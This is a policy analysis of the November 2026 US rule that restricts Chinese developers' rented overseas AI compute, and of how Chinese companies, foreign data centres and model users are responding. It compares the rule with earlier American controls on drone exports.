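The largest quick substitute for the lost compute is a stock of American chips, Nvidia H200s, in Hong Kong. Reuters reported on 5 November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter the mainland. Together they would provide half as much compute as Chinese companies rent abroad, and their large memory suits both training and inference. If they are still available, admitting them would help Chinese developers more in the short run than anything Huawei can make. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

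The November rule may also reduce the supply of Chinese-designed chips. Some Chinese companies have their designs manufactured abroad. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. If the Chinese companies turn to SMIC instead, they will compete for manufacturing capacity with Huawei and with makers of phone and car chips.

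### The first weeks after the November 2026 rule

The period since 19 November is a first, early test of how easily Chinese developers can replace rented chips. Existing tenants have a grace period until February, and the most specific reports of delay come from anonymous sources.

Two such people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One of them said the delay was partly due to American companies' safeguards against distillation, or training on a more capable model's outputs, and warned that the new rule could push the release into 2027.

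Only the warning is about compute, and it is a forecast. Z.ai was already behind when the rule arrived, so the rule probably had little to do with the original delay.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations said that Moonshot expects the six months between releases to at least double if it loses all its overseas compute, and that capacity in China could not make up the difference. The person estimated that Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.

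The expected doubling of the time between releases gives a rough idea of how much compute Moonshot thinks it can replace. If each release takes a fixed amount of training compute, the time between releases doubles when the compute available per month halves. Moonshot would therefore expect to keep or replace at most half of the compute it has now. This estimate is crude, since a release also takes research and testing, and Moonshot could choose to train a smaller model.

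#### Separating lost compute from distillation

A different unnamed source said that measures against distillation had slowed Moonshot too, and that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. Moonshot denied in July that K3's performance came from distillation. Anthropic says it observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its models in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributes to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

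Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later refinement of a model for particular tasks, and so delays intermediate releases first. Losing remote compute should instead mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

Z.ai's recent releases are reasonably consistent with a shortage of compute. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, while the much larger GLM-5.5 was still unfinished. Z.ai could evidently still improve an existing model, but nobody outside the company knows how much better GLM-5.4 would have been, or how much sooner it would have come out, with free access to American models' outputs.

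Comparing developers' releases after February should help show whether lost compute or distillation better explains any delays. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on training systems. If lost compute is the main problem, Moonshot's releases should be delayed more than Z.ai's. If Z.ai's are delayed just as much, distillation is the likelier explanation, because Anthropic accuses both companies of it but Z.ai has less overseas compute to lose.

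Executives have also warned of problems on the record. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of his company's next models (Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*). The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Although both men had some reason to lower investors' expectations, inventing a problem would have worried shareholders, which gave them good reason not to.

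Moonshot first looked for more Nvidia chips, stepping up its efforts to rent them in Europe. Approaching Chinese chip makers about training is still only a plan. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that other Chinese companies were exploring data centres in the United States and Europe, through local entities without obvious ties to China. In the earlier model's terms, these companies would rather find another third-country cloud than use a Chinese one, even at some legal risk.

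### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of keeping China dependent on American chips. He and other critics of export controls argue that denying Chinese companies these chips gives them a reason to develop their own. Supporters of the controls reply that the Chinese government decided long ago to replace American chips and will do so regardless of which ones the United States allows to be sold. The critics rely largely on evidence about how Chinese companies behave, while the supporters rely largely on evidence about the Chinese government's behavior.

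Chinese technology companies turned to domestic chips when export controls forced them to. After the United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu began testing Chinese alternatives, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*. They expected the switch to be expensive and to disrupt development for about three months, which helps explain why they had put it off. Eric Xu of Huawei has said that the controls forced his company to build its own supply chain (Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*). Huawei benefits from telling its customers this, but the claim is consistent with what the company did.

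The November rule seems to be having a similar effect. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said it had made everyone more determined to switch to Chinese chips. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, Pak (2026) interviewed Haishi Li, an economist in Hong Kong, who called the rule "great news" for Chinese chip makers because they now had the whole domestic market. Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design.

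Epoch AI describes how Huawei's Ascend chips could improve, as well as sell more, if Chinese developers train on them. Leading developers push hardware to its limits and find faults in the software. Nvidia has long learned from such customers, and Huawei would learn from the Chinese ones instead. An engineer who spends 2027 getting a training run to work on CANN, Huawei's software for the chips, would also make it easier for the next developer to leave Nvidia.

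The Chinese government, however, has had a plan for self-sufficiency in semiconductors since the mid-2010s (Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, 2025), years before the chip controls of October 2022. It has also refused American chips that Washington was willing to let China buy. When the United States decided in 2025 to allow the H20 again, Chinese officials told leading cloud companies to stop buying it, citing security concerns. That September a regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules (Techopedia's *China Bans Nvidia Chips*, 2025). In 2026 Beijing kept out the H200s in Hong Kong while Chinese developers were limiting what customers could do.

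Those refusals are strong evidence that selling more American chips would not end China's effort to replace them, but weaker evidence that the controls made no difference, because all of them came after 2022. By then Beijing had seen Washington cut off one chip after another, and ban the H20 and then allow it again within months. A government that had never faced such controls might have worried less about depending on Nvidia.

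Both accounts can be partly right, since Chinese companies preferred Nvidia while their government wanted them to use Chinese chips. Triolo says developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia. The government could not easily make companies accept worse hardware, and American controls helped it by removing the choice of Nvidia.

However, higher demand does not produce more chips while the factories are full. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion. Huawei based the forecast on orders it had long before the November rule. Extra orders from Moonshot would let Huawei raise prices and invest more, but new factories and better yields take years.

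American controls on manufacturing equipment work against that expansion. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) concludes that they delayed China's mass production of AI chips by years, but also predicts that export controls will strengthen parts of the Chinese chip industry. Controls on finished chips give Huawei more customers, but controls on equipment and memory limit how many it can supply. So far, the supply limits appear to have had the larger effect on how much compute China can make.

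#### What would tell the two accounts apart

Production plans from before the rule are the best baseline. SemiAnalysis had forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. If CXMT ends up close to that forecast, the rule will have added little capacity, but the critics will have a much stronger case if CXMT goes well beyond it after Chinese developers lose their overseas chips. Huawei's decision to bring forward the 960DT is part of the baseline because it came two months before the rule.

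A loosening of American controls would provide another test. If Washington allowed Blackwell sales for several years and Beijing still kept the chips out, it would be hard to argue that the controls were driving Chinese policy. If Beijing let them in and Chinese companies cancelled their Ascend orders, that would show the controls had mattered a great deal. Even if total sales did not change, a developer that moved its training to Huawei under pressure and stayed there once it could get Nvidia chips again would have made the lasting switch that Huang warns about.

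This dispute matters mostly for the end of the decade. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least ten times what Chinese companies now rent abroad. With that much supply, a restriction on foreign data centres could move large numbers of Chinese developers to Chinese clouds, which don't have the capacity for them now.

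## Do customers who lose American services turn to Chinese ones?

Few buyers outside China have so far replaced American chips or clouds with Chinese ones. Many have taken up Chinese models, including companies that never lost access to American ones. Most of these customers are bystanders whom the restrictions don't target, and they add to total risk only if they leave American providers. How easily they can leave depends on what they have to replace. A data centre replacing Nvidia chips needs thousands of scarce Huawei chips, while a software company replacing an American model may only have to download a Chinese one.

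### Foreign buyers of Huawei chips

Malaysia briefly looked like the critics' first clear example in May 2025. On 19 May, its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, along with a DeepSeek model. Her office retracted the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation, according to Bangkok Post's *Malaysia backtracks on Huawei AI deal*. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, presented the announcement as proof that the administration was scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule "just in time".

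The Diffusion Rule probably had little to do with the project. The rule would have let Malaysia import about 50,000 H100s. If Teo's units were single chips, the project would have used at most 6 percent of that allowance, although private data centre operators might have wanted the rest.

American pressure on the Chinese product probably mattered more. Six days before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules (CNA's *Malaysia minister retracts remarks on Huawei AI deal amid US-China tech rivalry*). The department first said this applied "anywhere in the world", then removed those words during a dispute with Beijing. This differs from carbon leakage too, because a country that taxes its own steel mills can't usually threaten people who buy foreign steel, while the United States can restrict its own chips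 and also make Huawei's legally risky to use.

Malaysia returned to the idea in September 2026, when its government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million), according to Bloomberg's sources in The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. This would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. The stated aim was to keep classified information and personal data out of reach of foreign laws, which a government could want even if it had unrestricted access to Nvidia chips.

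The United States responded with $50 million of support for the same project, about a tenth of the budget. The American and Malaysian governments announced their cooperation on 18 November, two days after Washington announced the new chip rule, and said American companies might also have roles (The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*). Malaysia kept the right to choose its suppliers, so Huawei could still win the contract.

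In a similar case in Egypt, Huawei bid in 2026 to build AI data centres for the government within 12 months, using 1,408 of its Ascend 950 chips for training and 600 chips for inference. The US State Department then tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (2026). Epoch AI rates the best current Ascend at about half an H100. The whole order would therefore come to roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, and Tencent's cancelled lease with Oracle was at least 230 times as large.

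| Place | Date | Huawei's offer or plan | Last reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia | 2025 | A couple of thousand of its second-best chips | No completed deal |
| Malaysia | May 2025 | 3,000 units | Malaysia withdrew the announcement |
| Latin America | June 2026 | Ascend chips for the region | Huawei was considering it |
| Egypt | August 2026 | 2,008 chips | Washington was preparing a rival bid |
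| Malaysia | September 2026 | Ascend 910C chips for the national project | No decision; US support since November |
| South Korea | Late 2026 | Its first AI chip launch there | Huawei was preparing it |

*Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) describes the plans for Latin America, and *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) describes those for South Korea. South Korea would have had almost unrestricted access to American chips under the Diffusion Rule, and it is not among the five countries in the November rule. Chen attributes Huawei's opening there to rising demand for AI infrastructure. Huawei evidently looks for customers wherever chips are in demand, whether or not Washington has restricted sales there.

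Evidence from the Gulf is more favourable to the critics. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced deals to send the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia tens of thousands of American chips, and probably more than a million eventually. Huawei had approached buyers in the Gulf that year and sold them nothing. Supporters of open sales can argue that American supply kept Huawei out, although Huawei also completed no sale in Southeast Asia and was offering Gulf buyers its second-best chip because it could not make enough of the better one.

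Huawei's management says supply is the main obstacle. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company had no plan for a full international expansion because it could not "even satisfy the demand in China" (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). He added that Huawei supplied limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but did not name them. A few Ascend chips may already be running abroad, although in August The Next Web knew of no confirmed export.

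Because of this shortage, the more one of two of the critics' worries comes true, the less the other can. An Ascend chip that Huawei ships to Cairo is one that DeepSeek or Moonshot cannot have. In the earlier model, more bystanders can move to Chinese chips only if the substitution rate among the targeted developers falls. Beijing might accept this tradeoff for the prestige of a government contract, but it would give up compute that its own developers badly need.

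### Chinese clouds abroad

Foreign customers can also rent Chinese chips without importing them. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to customers outside China on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the American rule took effect. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the head of Huawei Cloud had announced the timetable in September, so the launch date is weak evidence that Huawei was responding to the rule. Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. It is too early to know who has signed up.

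Chinese cloud providers have a small share of the world market. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60 percent of the market in the third quarter of 2025. Alibaba had about 4 percent, and Huawei and Tencent had less. Most of the Chinese providers' customers are in China, so their share elsewhere is even smaller. These figures also include ordinary storage and business software, where export controls on AI chips hardly matter.

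The places where Chinese clouds are expanding don't match those that American rules restrict. In September 2025 Alibaba announced plans for its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Brazil has since come under the November rule, but France and the Netherlands were both in the Diffusion Rule's most favoured tier, as Harithas sets out. Alibaba presumably wanted ordinary customers there, including Chinese companies doing business in Europe. A Chinese cloud's growth therefore isn't in itself evidence that American restrictions are helping it.

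### How data centres reacted to the November rule

Southeast Asian operators had the clearest reason to drop American chips. Operators without an American parent company now need a licence to buy these chips in four Southeast Asian countries, and they can't rent much compute to Chinese customers. But in the first weeks, operators mostly looked for ways to keep buying from Nvidia.

The data centre company Digital Realty had more applicants than it could fit in the 50 megawatts available at a new site in Singapore. Serene Nah, who runs its Asia-Pacific business, said the company might favour tenants that could import chips more easily under the new rules (The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*). Those tenants will often be American because of the exemption. Keppel, a Singaporean operator, expected little effect because American hyperscalers had already taken most of its capacity in the city.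 In Malaysia, YTL said the rule did not affect its co-location services, according to The Business Times.

Analysts disagreed about the size of the effect more than its direction. The brokerage CGS International expected American hyperscalers to gain, and analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian bank, thought demand would increasingly favour American customers and operators without links to China (The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*). Foo Zhiwei of Macquarie Capital forecast a "slowdown, not a halt". Cristina Brayton-Lewis, a partner at the law firm White & Case, said some projects might not get licences and others might get them late or with burdensome conditions.

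DBS, a Singaporean bank, came closest to the displacement argument when it said investment could shift to places and operators with fewer regulatory hurdles. Those could be American companies, which have the exemption, or countries outside the list of five, and either could keep using Nvidia chips.

An analyst at RHB, another Malaysian bank, thought that cloud providers might start buying from several chip suppliers to depend less on any one. That could eventually help Huawei, but it could equally help AMD. Leading AI developers are already moving away from Nvidia for reasons unrelated to export controls. According to a JPMorgan report summarised by NDTV Profit, Nvidia's share of their future computing agreements has fallen to 39 percent, from more than 80 percent in 2023–2025, because they are turning to their own chips and rival suppliers.

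#### Nvidia's limit on Chinese tenants

Nvidia began pushing operators away from Chinese customers before the government did. The Financial Times reported on 3 November that Nvidia's sales staff had been telling operators about the 49 percent cap since the summer. CNBC later reported a stricter version, in which Nvidia would not currently sell chips to anyone who rents more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. CNBC cited two people familiar with private communications, and Nvidia did not respond to its questions (UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*). Nvidia had also warned buyers that the Remote Access Security Act, if passed, could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action.

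A neocloud that rented 6,000 of its 10,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies would have to cut that number to 5,000 before buying more, and find other customers for the 1,000 chips this freed up. A Singapore-based provider told the Financial Times that it was very hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and that strict enforcement would hurt its business. Some data centres were already looking for customers in other countries, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigió que más de la mitad de sus ventas de nube* (2026).

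These operators could have kept their Chinese tenants and given up Nvidia, but they seem to have judged that access to its next generation of chips was worth more, even while non-Chinese customers were scarce. The Malaysian government made a similar choice. Its trade minister, Johari Ghani, said on 18 November that operators unwilling to follow American rules should not operate in Malaysia (The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

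#### What the region may lose

The commercial damage could still be large. About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates reported by The Straits Times. A banker in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had paused new deals, and he expected the industry to wait three to six months for clarity. DayOne, the Johor operator, has paused its stock market listing.

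A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He explained that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity before they had tenants, to lock in the price, and had set aside half of that capacity for Chinese clients. Some of the capacity they are now cancelling was therefore meant for customers they did not yet have, so cancelling it displaces nobody.

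The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that in the worst case, with six months of disruption to data centres and a quarter of the capacity under construction postponed, Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The government was expecting growth of 4.8 to 5.3 percent in 2026, so the loss would be noticeable but would give Malaysia little reason to break with Washington.

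For other customers in the region, the rule may make American chips easier to rent for a while. If Chinese tenants have to leave when the grace period ends in February, operators will need new customers for the chips those tenants rented. A Thai start-up paying high prices for Nvidia capacity would then have less reason to try Huawei's. That could change after a year or two if licences slow the arrival of new chips and the old ones become outdated.

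### Three times that customers lost American models

Models offer a more direct test, because American suppliers have cut off existing foreign users at least three times.

| Cut-off | Who lost access | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Developers in China and other unsupported places who used its models through its programming interface | Chinese models; OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, for eligible businesses |
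| Anthropic, September 2025 | Companies more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever they operate | Chinese models; other American models, if their suppliers allowed it |
| US government, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | All foreign nationals, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only | Older Anthropic models, other American models and Chinese models |

#### OpenAI's block in China

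OpenAI had never officially served China, but Chinese developers reached its models through intermediaries or by disguising their location. In June 2024, OpenAI told these developers it would block this traffic from 9 July. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) responded by offering free usage or help with switching. These companies clearly expected to win customers, but neither they nor OpenAI published how many developers switched.

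Two other things make the effect hard to isolate. China's rules on generative AI were already pushing companies serving the Chinese public towards domestic models registered with the authorities, so many of the largest users would not have been building on OpenAI anyway. In January 2025, DeepSeek also released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download free. Developers adopted it in large numbers, both in China and in countries where OpenAI had not blocked access.

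#### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its existing ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group, for example, could no longer use Claude, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. Zhipu again advertised a cheap replacement. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, but that estimate doesn't show whether the customers went to Zhipu, to OpenAI or to no other provider.

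Some Chinese companies that Anthropic does not serve appear to have kept using its models without permission, for distillation. Moonshot reportedly turned to other American models, Google's and Meta's, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Distillation is an unusual case, however, because the developer wants to learn from a model better than its own, while a company that only needs help with its bookkeeping can use a weaker one.

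#### The suspension of June 2026

The third cut-off came from the US government and affected allies as well as rivals. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government had reportedly learned of a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The letter gave no date for restoring access, and the suspension lasted 19 days.

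Very few foreign customers had much to replace when the order cut off their access. Fable 5 had been public for barely a week, and only a small circle of partners could use Mythos 5, as Yasmine Abdillahi notes in her analysis for the Atlantic Council. A foreign company could fall back on the model it had been using at the start of June. The order is therefore a limited test of whether customers switch, even though it came without warning and left American users as a comparison group. Nobody has published usage figures that show a move to Chinese models in those weeks, and a lack of movement wouldn't prove much either.

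The order may have influenced plans more than usage. Abdillahi lists four ways for African institutions to protect themselves: requiring AI companies to run their models locally, buying from suppliers outside the United States, building African capacity, and negotiating with Washington as a bloc. She thinks collective negotiation is the most urgent because only it could work quickly. Local hosting might not help, since an American order can still apply to the American company that owns the model. Chinese companies already supply parts of the AI systems in several African countries, often at lower prices, but she argues that buying more from them would replace one foreign dependency with another.

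That objection applies less to Chinese open-weight models, because a bank in Nairobi, for example, can keep running a model it has downloaded whatever the Chinese or American government later decides. The bank would still depend on foreign suppliers for new versions and for chips.

### How far price and openness explain Chinese models' growth

Chinese models were gaining foreign users well before the US government suspended anyone's access. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found in November 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of the site's model downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, reported that Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1 percent of its weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks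 of 2025, and averaged about 13 percent over the year.

Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model a thousand times through automated systems while another downloads it once and serves a million people. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and it misses big companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its figures probably overstate how far ordinary businesses have switched to Chinese models, though the shift itself is clear enough.

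Most of these users could have bought an American model. The American companies among them use Chinese models for coding, automation and routine tasks, according to Chanana, the Saxo strategist (The Straits Times). JPMorgan has told Nvidia investors to watch the company's reliance on Chinese open-weight models. Companies in the United States still have access to American models, so they must have other reasons for choosing Chinese ones, such as price and the freedom to download and adapt them.

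To find the effect of a restriction, one would have to compare customers who lost access with similar customers who kept it. Suppose that 20 percent of each group used Chinese models beforehand. A year later the share is 50 percent among those who lost access and 40 percent among those who didn't (the numbers are invented). The simple before-and-after comparison gives an increase of 30 points, but 20 of those points would have come anyway:

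Effect of the restriction = (50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 points

No public data allow this calculation for any of the three cut-offs. Critics usually cite a figure like the 30 points, which combines the effect of the restriction with the effects of everything else that made Chinese models attractive in the same period.

Restrictions may still have contributed indirectly. In February 2025 Harithas predicted that the Diffusion Rule would encourage countries in its middle tier to turn to open models, with China as the main supplier. The rule would have controlled the weights of advanced models trained on American-controlled hardware but exempted published weights, which would have given developers a reason to publish. Open Chinese models spread much as he expected, but the US government never enforced the rule. It is more plausible that the models would have spread anyway than that the threat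 of the rule was enough, because they spread in the United States too.

Chip controls could also have influenced what Chinese developers released. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can publish its model's weights and let others run them. If this happened, American restrictions would be one reason Chinese models are openly available, even to users who faced no restrictions. This explanation is hard to test, since Meta and Mistral also published weights without facing a shortage caused by export controls.

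The US government could also restrict Chinese models. Chanana says that Chinese developers increasingly worry about this, and that such restrictions would raise costs for American companies and others. The restrictions would also be hard to enforce on a model file that thousands of people have already copied.

### Why a model is easier to replace than a training cluster

A company that uses a model over the internet can change suppliers by changing the address its software sends text to, the access key and the name of the model. Many Chinese developers copy the format of OpenAI's or Anthropic's interface so that the rest of the customer's software needs little change. The customer still has to test whether the new model does the work well. A small software company can switch in an afternoon, but a hospital or bank may need months for legal and security approval.

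Running an open-weight model in-house takes more effort but surprisingly little hardware. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, takes up about 750 gigabytes if each parameter uses one byte. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware, so a server with eight of them has:

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

That leaves about 378 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. One such server could support a modest number of users, and a larger company would buy or rent several. A customer replacing a model needs eight chips or a few dozen, compared with the 100,000 in Tencent's lease with Oracle. It can get them almost anywhere, including from an American cloud provider.

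Models also differ from chips because they can be copied. A chip that Huawei sells in Egypt is unavailable to users in China, but any number of companies in both countries can run a model that Moonshot publishes. Moonshot's shortage of compute did not stop anyone with their own hardware from using Kimi K3 once the weights were published.

A training cluster has none of these advantages. The developer needs thousands of chips in one place, with fast connections between them, for weeks or months. To switch providers, it has to move its data and, if it leaves Nvidia, rewrite and debug software that its engineers have tuned for years. DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 and failed, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

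The risk of losing bystanders is therefore much greater when governments restrict models than when they restrict chips. In the earlier model, B has stayed close to zero for Chinese chips because Huawei has few to sell, but supply doesn't limit downloads of Chinese AI models. The next suspension may also last longer than 19 days or cover a model that businesses have used for a year. Customers who can leave an American model in an afternoon can usually come back just as quickly, unless they have decided that an American supplier is too unreliable to build on. A developer that has spent a year rebuilding its training software for Huawei's chips has much more to lose by returning.

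## What happened when the United States restricted drones, satellites and encryption?

The controls on AI chips are only four years old, too recent to show whether customers who leave American suppliers come back. Three other American controls have longer records. The government has limited exports of large drones since 1987, treated commercial satellites as weapons from 1999 to 2014, and limited the strength of exported encryption during the 1990s. Foreign suppliers gained business in all three markets, and American companies blamed the rules. The evidence that the rules drove customers to foreign suppliers is strongest for drones. American satellite manufacturers regained their lost market share before the government changed the rule.

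### Armed drones

The drone limits come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members. They agree to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I systems, which can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In 1987, drones mostly flew one-way missions to test the accuracy of missiles, so the founders grouped them with missiles. Later drones such as the American Predator and Reaper return to base like ordinary aircraft, but the missile limits still applied to them.

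The US government applied the limits strictly, even to friendly countries. It refused to sell drones that could carry large payloads to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* notes. It also refused Jordan an unarmed version of the Predator that it had sold to the Emirates. Jordan then reportedly bought two Chinese CH-4B drones, and *Jordan*, a profile by the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the refusal as the likely reason.

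China is not a member of the regime, but it promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines. It says its export drones fall just below the Category I limits. Its drone sales grew quickly, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) quoted in The National Interest.

| Period | Armed drones exported by China | Armed drones exported by the United States |
|---|---|---|
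| 2009–13 | 10, to 2 countries | 3, all to the United Kingdom |
| 2014–18 | 153, to 13 countries | 5, all to the United Kingdom |

The Emirates accounted for 22.1 percent of China's drone sales up to 2018, Saudi Arabia for 19.3 percent, Egypt for 15.5 percent and Pakistan for 13.8 percent, according to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*. Iraq also bought Chinese drones. Several of these buyers were close American defence partners that Washington had no wish to push toward China.

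*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies, according to Majalla's reprint of the full article. In a statistical analysis of data from 1994 to 2019, *Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that until 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it obtained armed drones. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them, which the paper attributes to China's entry into the market.

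This is better evidence than a rising sales figure because it compares two kinds of buyer before and after the change. However, it measures the effect of Chinese supply rather than of American restrictions. China might have started exporting armed drones even if the United States had been selling them freely, and the study can't show how many buyers would then have chosen American ones.

#### Conditions on use

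Buyers who chose Chinese drones avoided the constraints that came with American ones. The American policy of 2015 required customers to follow international humanitarian and human rights law, and forbade them to use drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers. The United States could also stop supplying spare parts and ammunition, while China placed no such restrictions on its customers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018).

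Drones are therefore the closest comparison for the claim that restrictions send customers to less constrained suppliers. In the earlier model, k for drones was probably well above 1. The comparison makes the critics' case look stronger than it is in one respect, because American cloud companies have attached far fewer conditions to their chips than the Pentagon's suppliers attach to a Reaper drone.

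Some customers regretted the purchase. According to the defence publisher Janes, Iraq had more than ten CH-4s, but maintenance problems left only one fully fit for missions in 2019, and Jordan put its own up for sale that year. Janes later reported that Iraq had to sign a contract with the manufacturer in 2021 to get its drones flying again. So Iraq had avoided American conditions but still depended on a foreign supplier for repairs.

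#### Other reasons for China's sales

Low prices, fast delivery and easy financing also helped China, according to Army Recognition's *US Drone Policy Reform Confronts Chinese UAV Influence and Reinforces Allied Defense*. China also has unusual industrial strength in drones. Its drones are not the best on the market, but the Chinese company DJI dominates much of the civilian trade, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Sky’s the Limit* (2025).

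Low prices and lax conditions probably don't fully explain China's armed drone sales, because they should have helped China sell its other weapons too. Herlevi (2023), in *April Herlevi Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China's share of world arms sales had stayed at about 5 percent, although it was selling armed drones to countries that other suppliers' restrictions had shut out. Low prices and lax conditions apparently made little difference to China's other arms sales, which suggests that the lack of competing sellers mattered for drones.

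China's military drone sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 it had lost its lead to Turkey. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 69 sales of armed military drones by Turkey (65 percent), China (26 percent) and the United States (8 percent) between 2018 and September 2023. By early 2025, 48 states operated armed drones of the Reaper's general class, and 23 of them had got their first from Turkey, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025).

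Turkey's NATO membership gave Washington only limited influence over how customers used Turkish drones. In December 2021, the United States reportedly raised humanitarian concerns about their use in Ethiopia. Turkey dismissed the criticism, according to unofficial reports cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2022), and replied that it attached humanitarian provisions to its arms sales.

#### After the United States relaxed its limits

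In July 2020 the US government reinterpreted the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) so that exports of drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour no longer faced a presumption of denial, but it still rarely exported armed drones. In September 2025 it began reviewing drone exports as it does fighter aircraft exports. That change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reaper drones that Saudi Arabia had requested in the spring, according to Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

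Saudi Arabia had been one of China's biggest drone customers, so its request shows that years of buying Chinese drones had not ended its interest in American ones. Other buyers in the region may be harder to win back, since some have coordinated with Beijing on manufacturing, according to the Washington Institute.

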